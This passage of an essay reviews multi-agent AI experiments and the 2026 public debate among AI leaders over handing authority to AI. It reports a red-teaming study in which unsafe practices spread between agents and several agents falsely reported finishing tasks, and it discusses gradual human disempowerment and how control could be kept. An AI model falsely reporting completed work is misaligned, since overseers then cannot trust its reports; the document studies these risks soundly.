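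In another 2025 experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shopping agents tended to accept the first offer they received. The researchers estimated that this gave speed 10 to 30 times the advantage of quality, though no customer wanted a market that worked this way.

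In a less controlled experiment, described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts, a chat service and computers to run. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and several agents reported finishing tasks when they had not. Soviet planners had a similar problem with false reports from factory managers.

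These experiments show that groups of agents produce outcomes nobody planned. They don't show whether this would happen faster than governors could notice and respond, because none of them measured a regulator's response time. AI agents are easier to govern than people in some ways. Software can record every message, and a regulator could test a new rule on thousands of copies of an agent before applying it. The owner of a market could also reduce the advantage of speed by holding all offers until a deadline. These measures would be much harder to apply across an economy where thousands of companies ran different agents and kept their records private.

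### Handing over control and losing it

In November 2026 AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever give AI such authority. Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to hand some "life-critical" decisions to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He had also said that people would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

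Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports for Newsweek that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without substantially changing what they build. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) adds that Amodei would accept slowing or stopping some uses of AI to give people time to adapt to job losses.

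Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. His remarks and his denial are compatible if the "life-critical" decisions are tasks like driving. Autonomous weapons are harder to treat as such a task, because a government's power depends partly on who will fight for it.

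Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro, and treated it as something people could refuse. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, also rejected a "handover" but was less sure that refusing would be enough. In *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, Kanchwala reports that Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits. Wang wants the industry to leave its "default path", but did not say whether Meta is on it.

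Some people would choose to hand control to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and where most of humanity would consent. An employee at a large AI company expected people to have no choice, telling Teslo that permanent disempowerment was "not my preferred outcome" but that nobody could now stop superintelligence.

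In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes handing control to AI systems but thinks that every known alternative, except not building superintelligence, is worse or would collapse. That may be too pessimistic about institutions nobody has tried yet, but saying that people should stay in control does not explain how they would.

People can delegate a decision without losing control of it. In 1997 Britain's government let the Bank of England set interest rates. The law that followed defined the bank's goals and allowed the government to take the power back temporarily in an emergency. When decisions shift to AI systems gradually, no such law governs the change, and there may be no clear moment when anyone could object.

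Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful for deciding what to delegate on purpose, but it gives much less protection against the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, which happens one task at a time. Soldiers, tax officials and engineers perform tasks, and rulers have had to listen to people partly because people did this work. The legal right to take a task back isn't enough either. A government can remove an AI system from its electricity grid only if enough engineers still know how to run the grid without it. The government could check this with regular drills.
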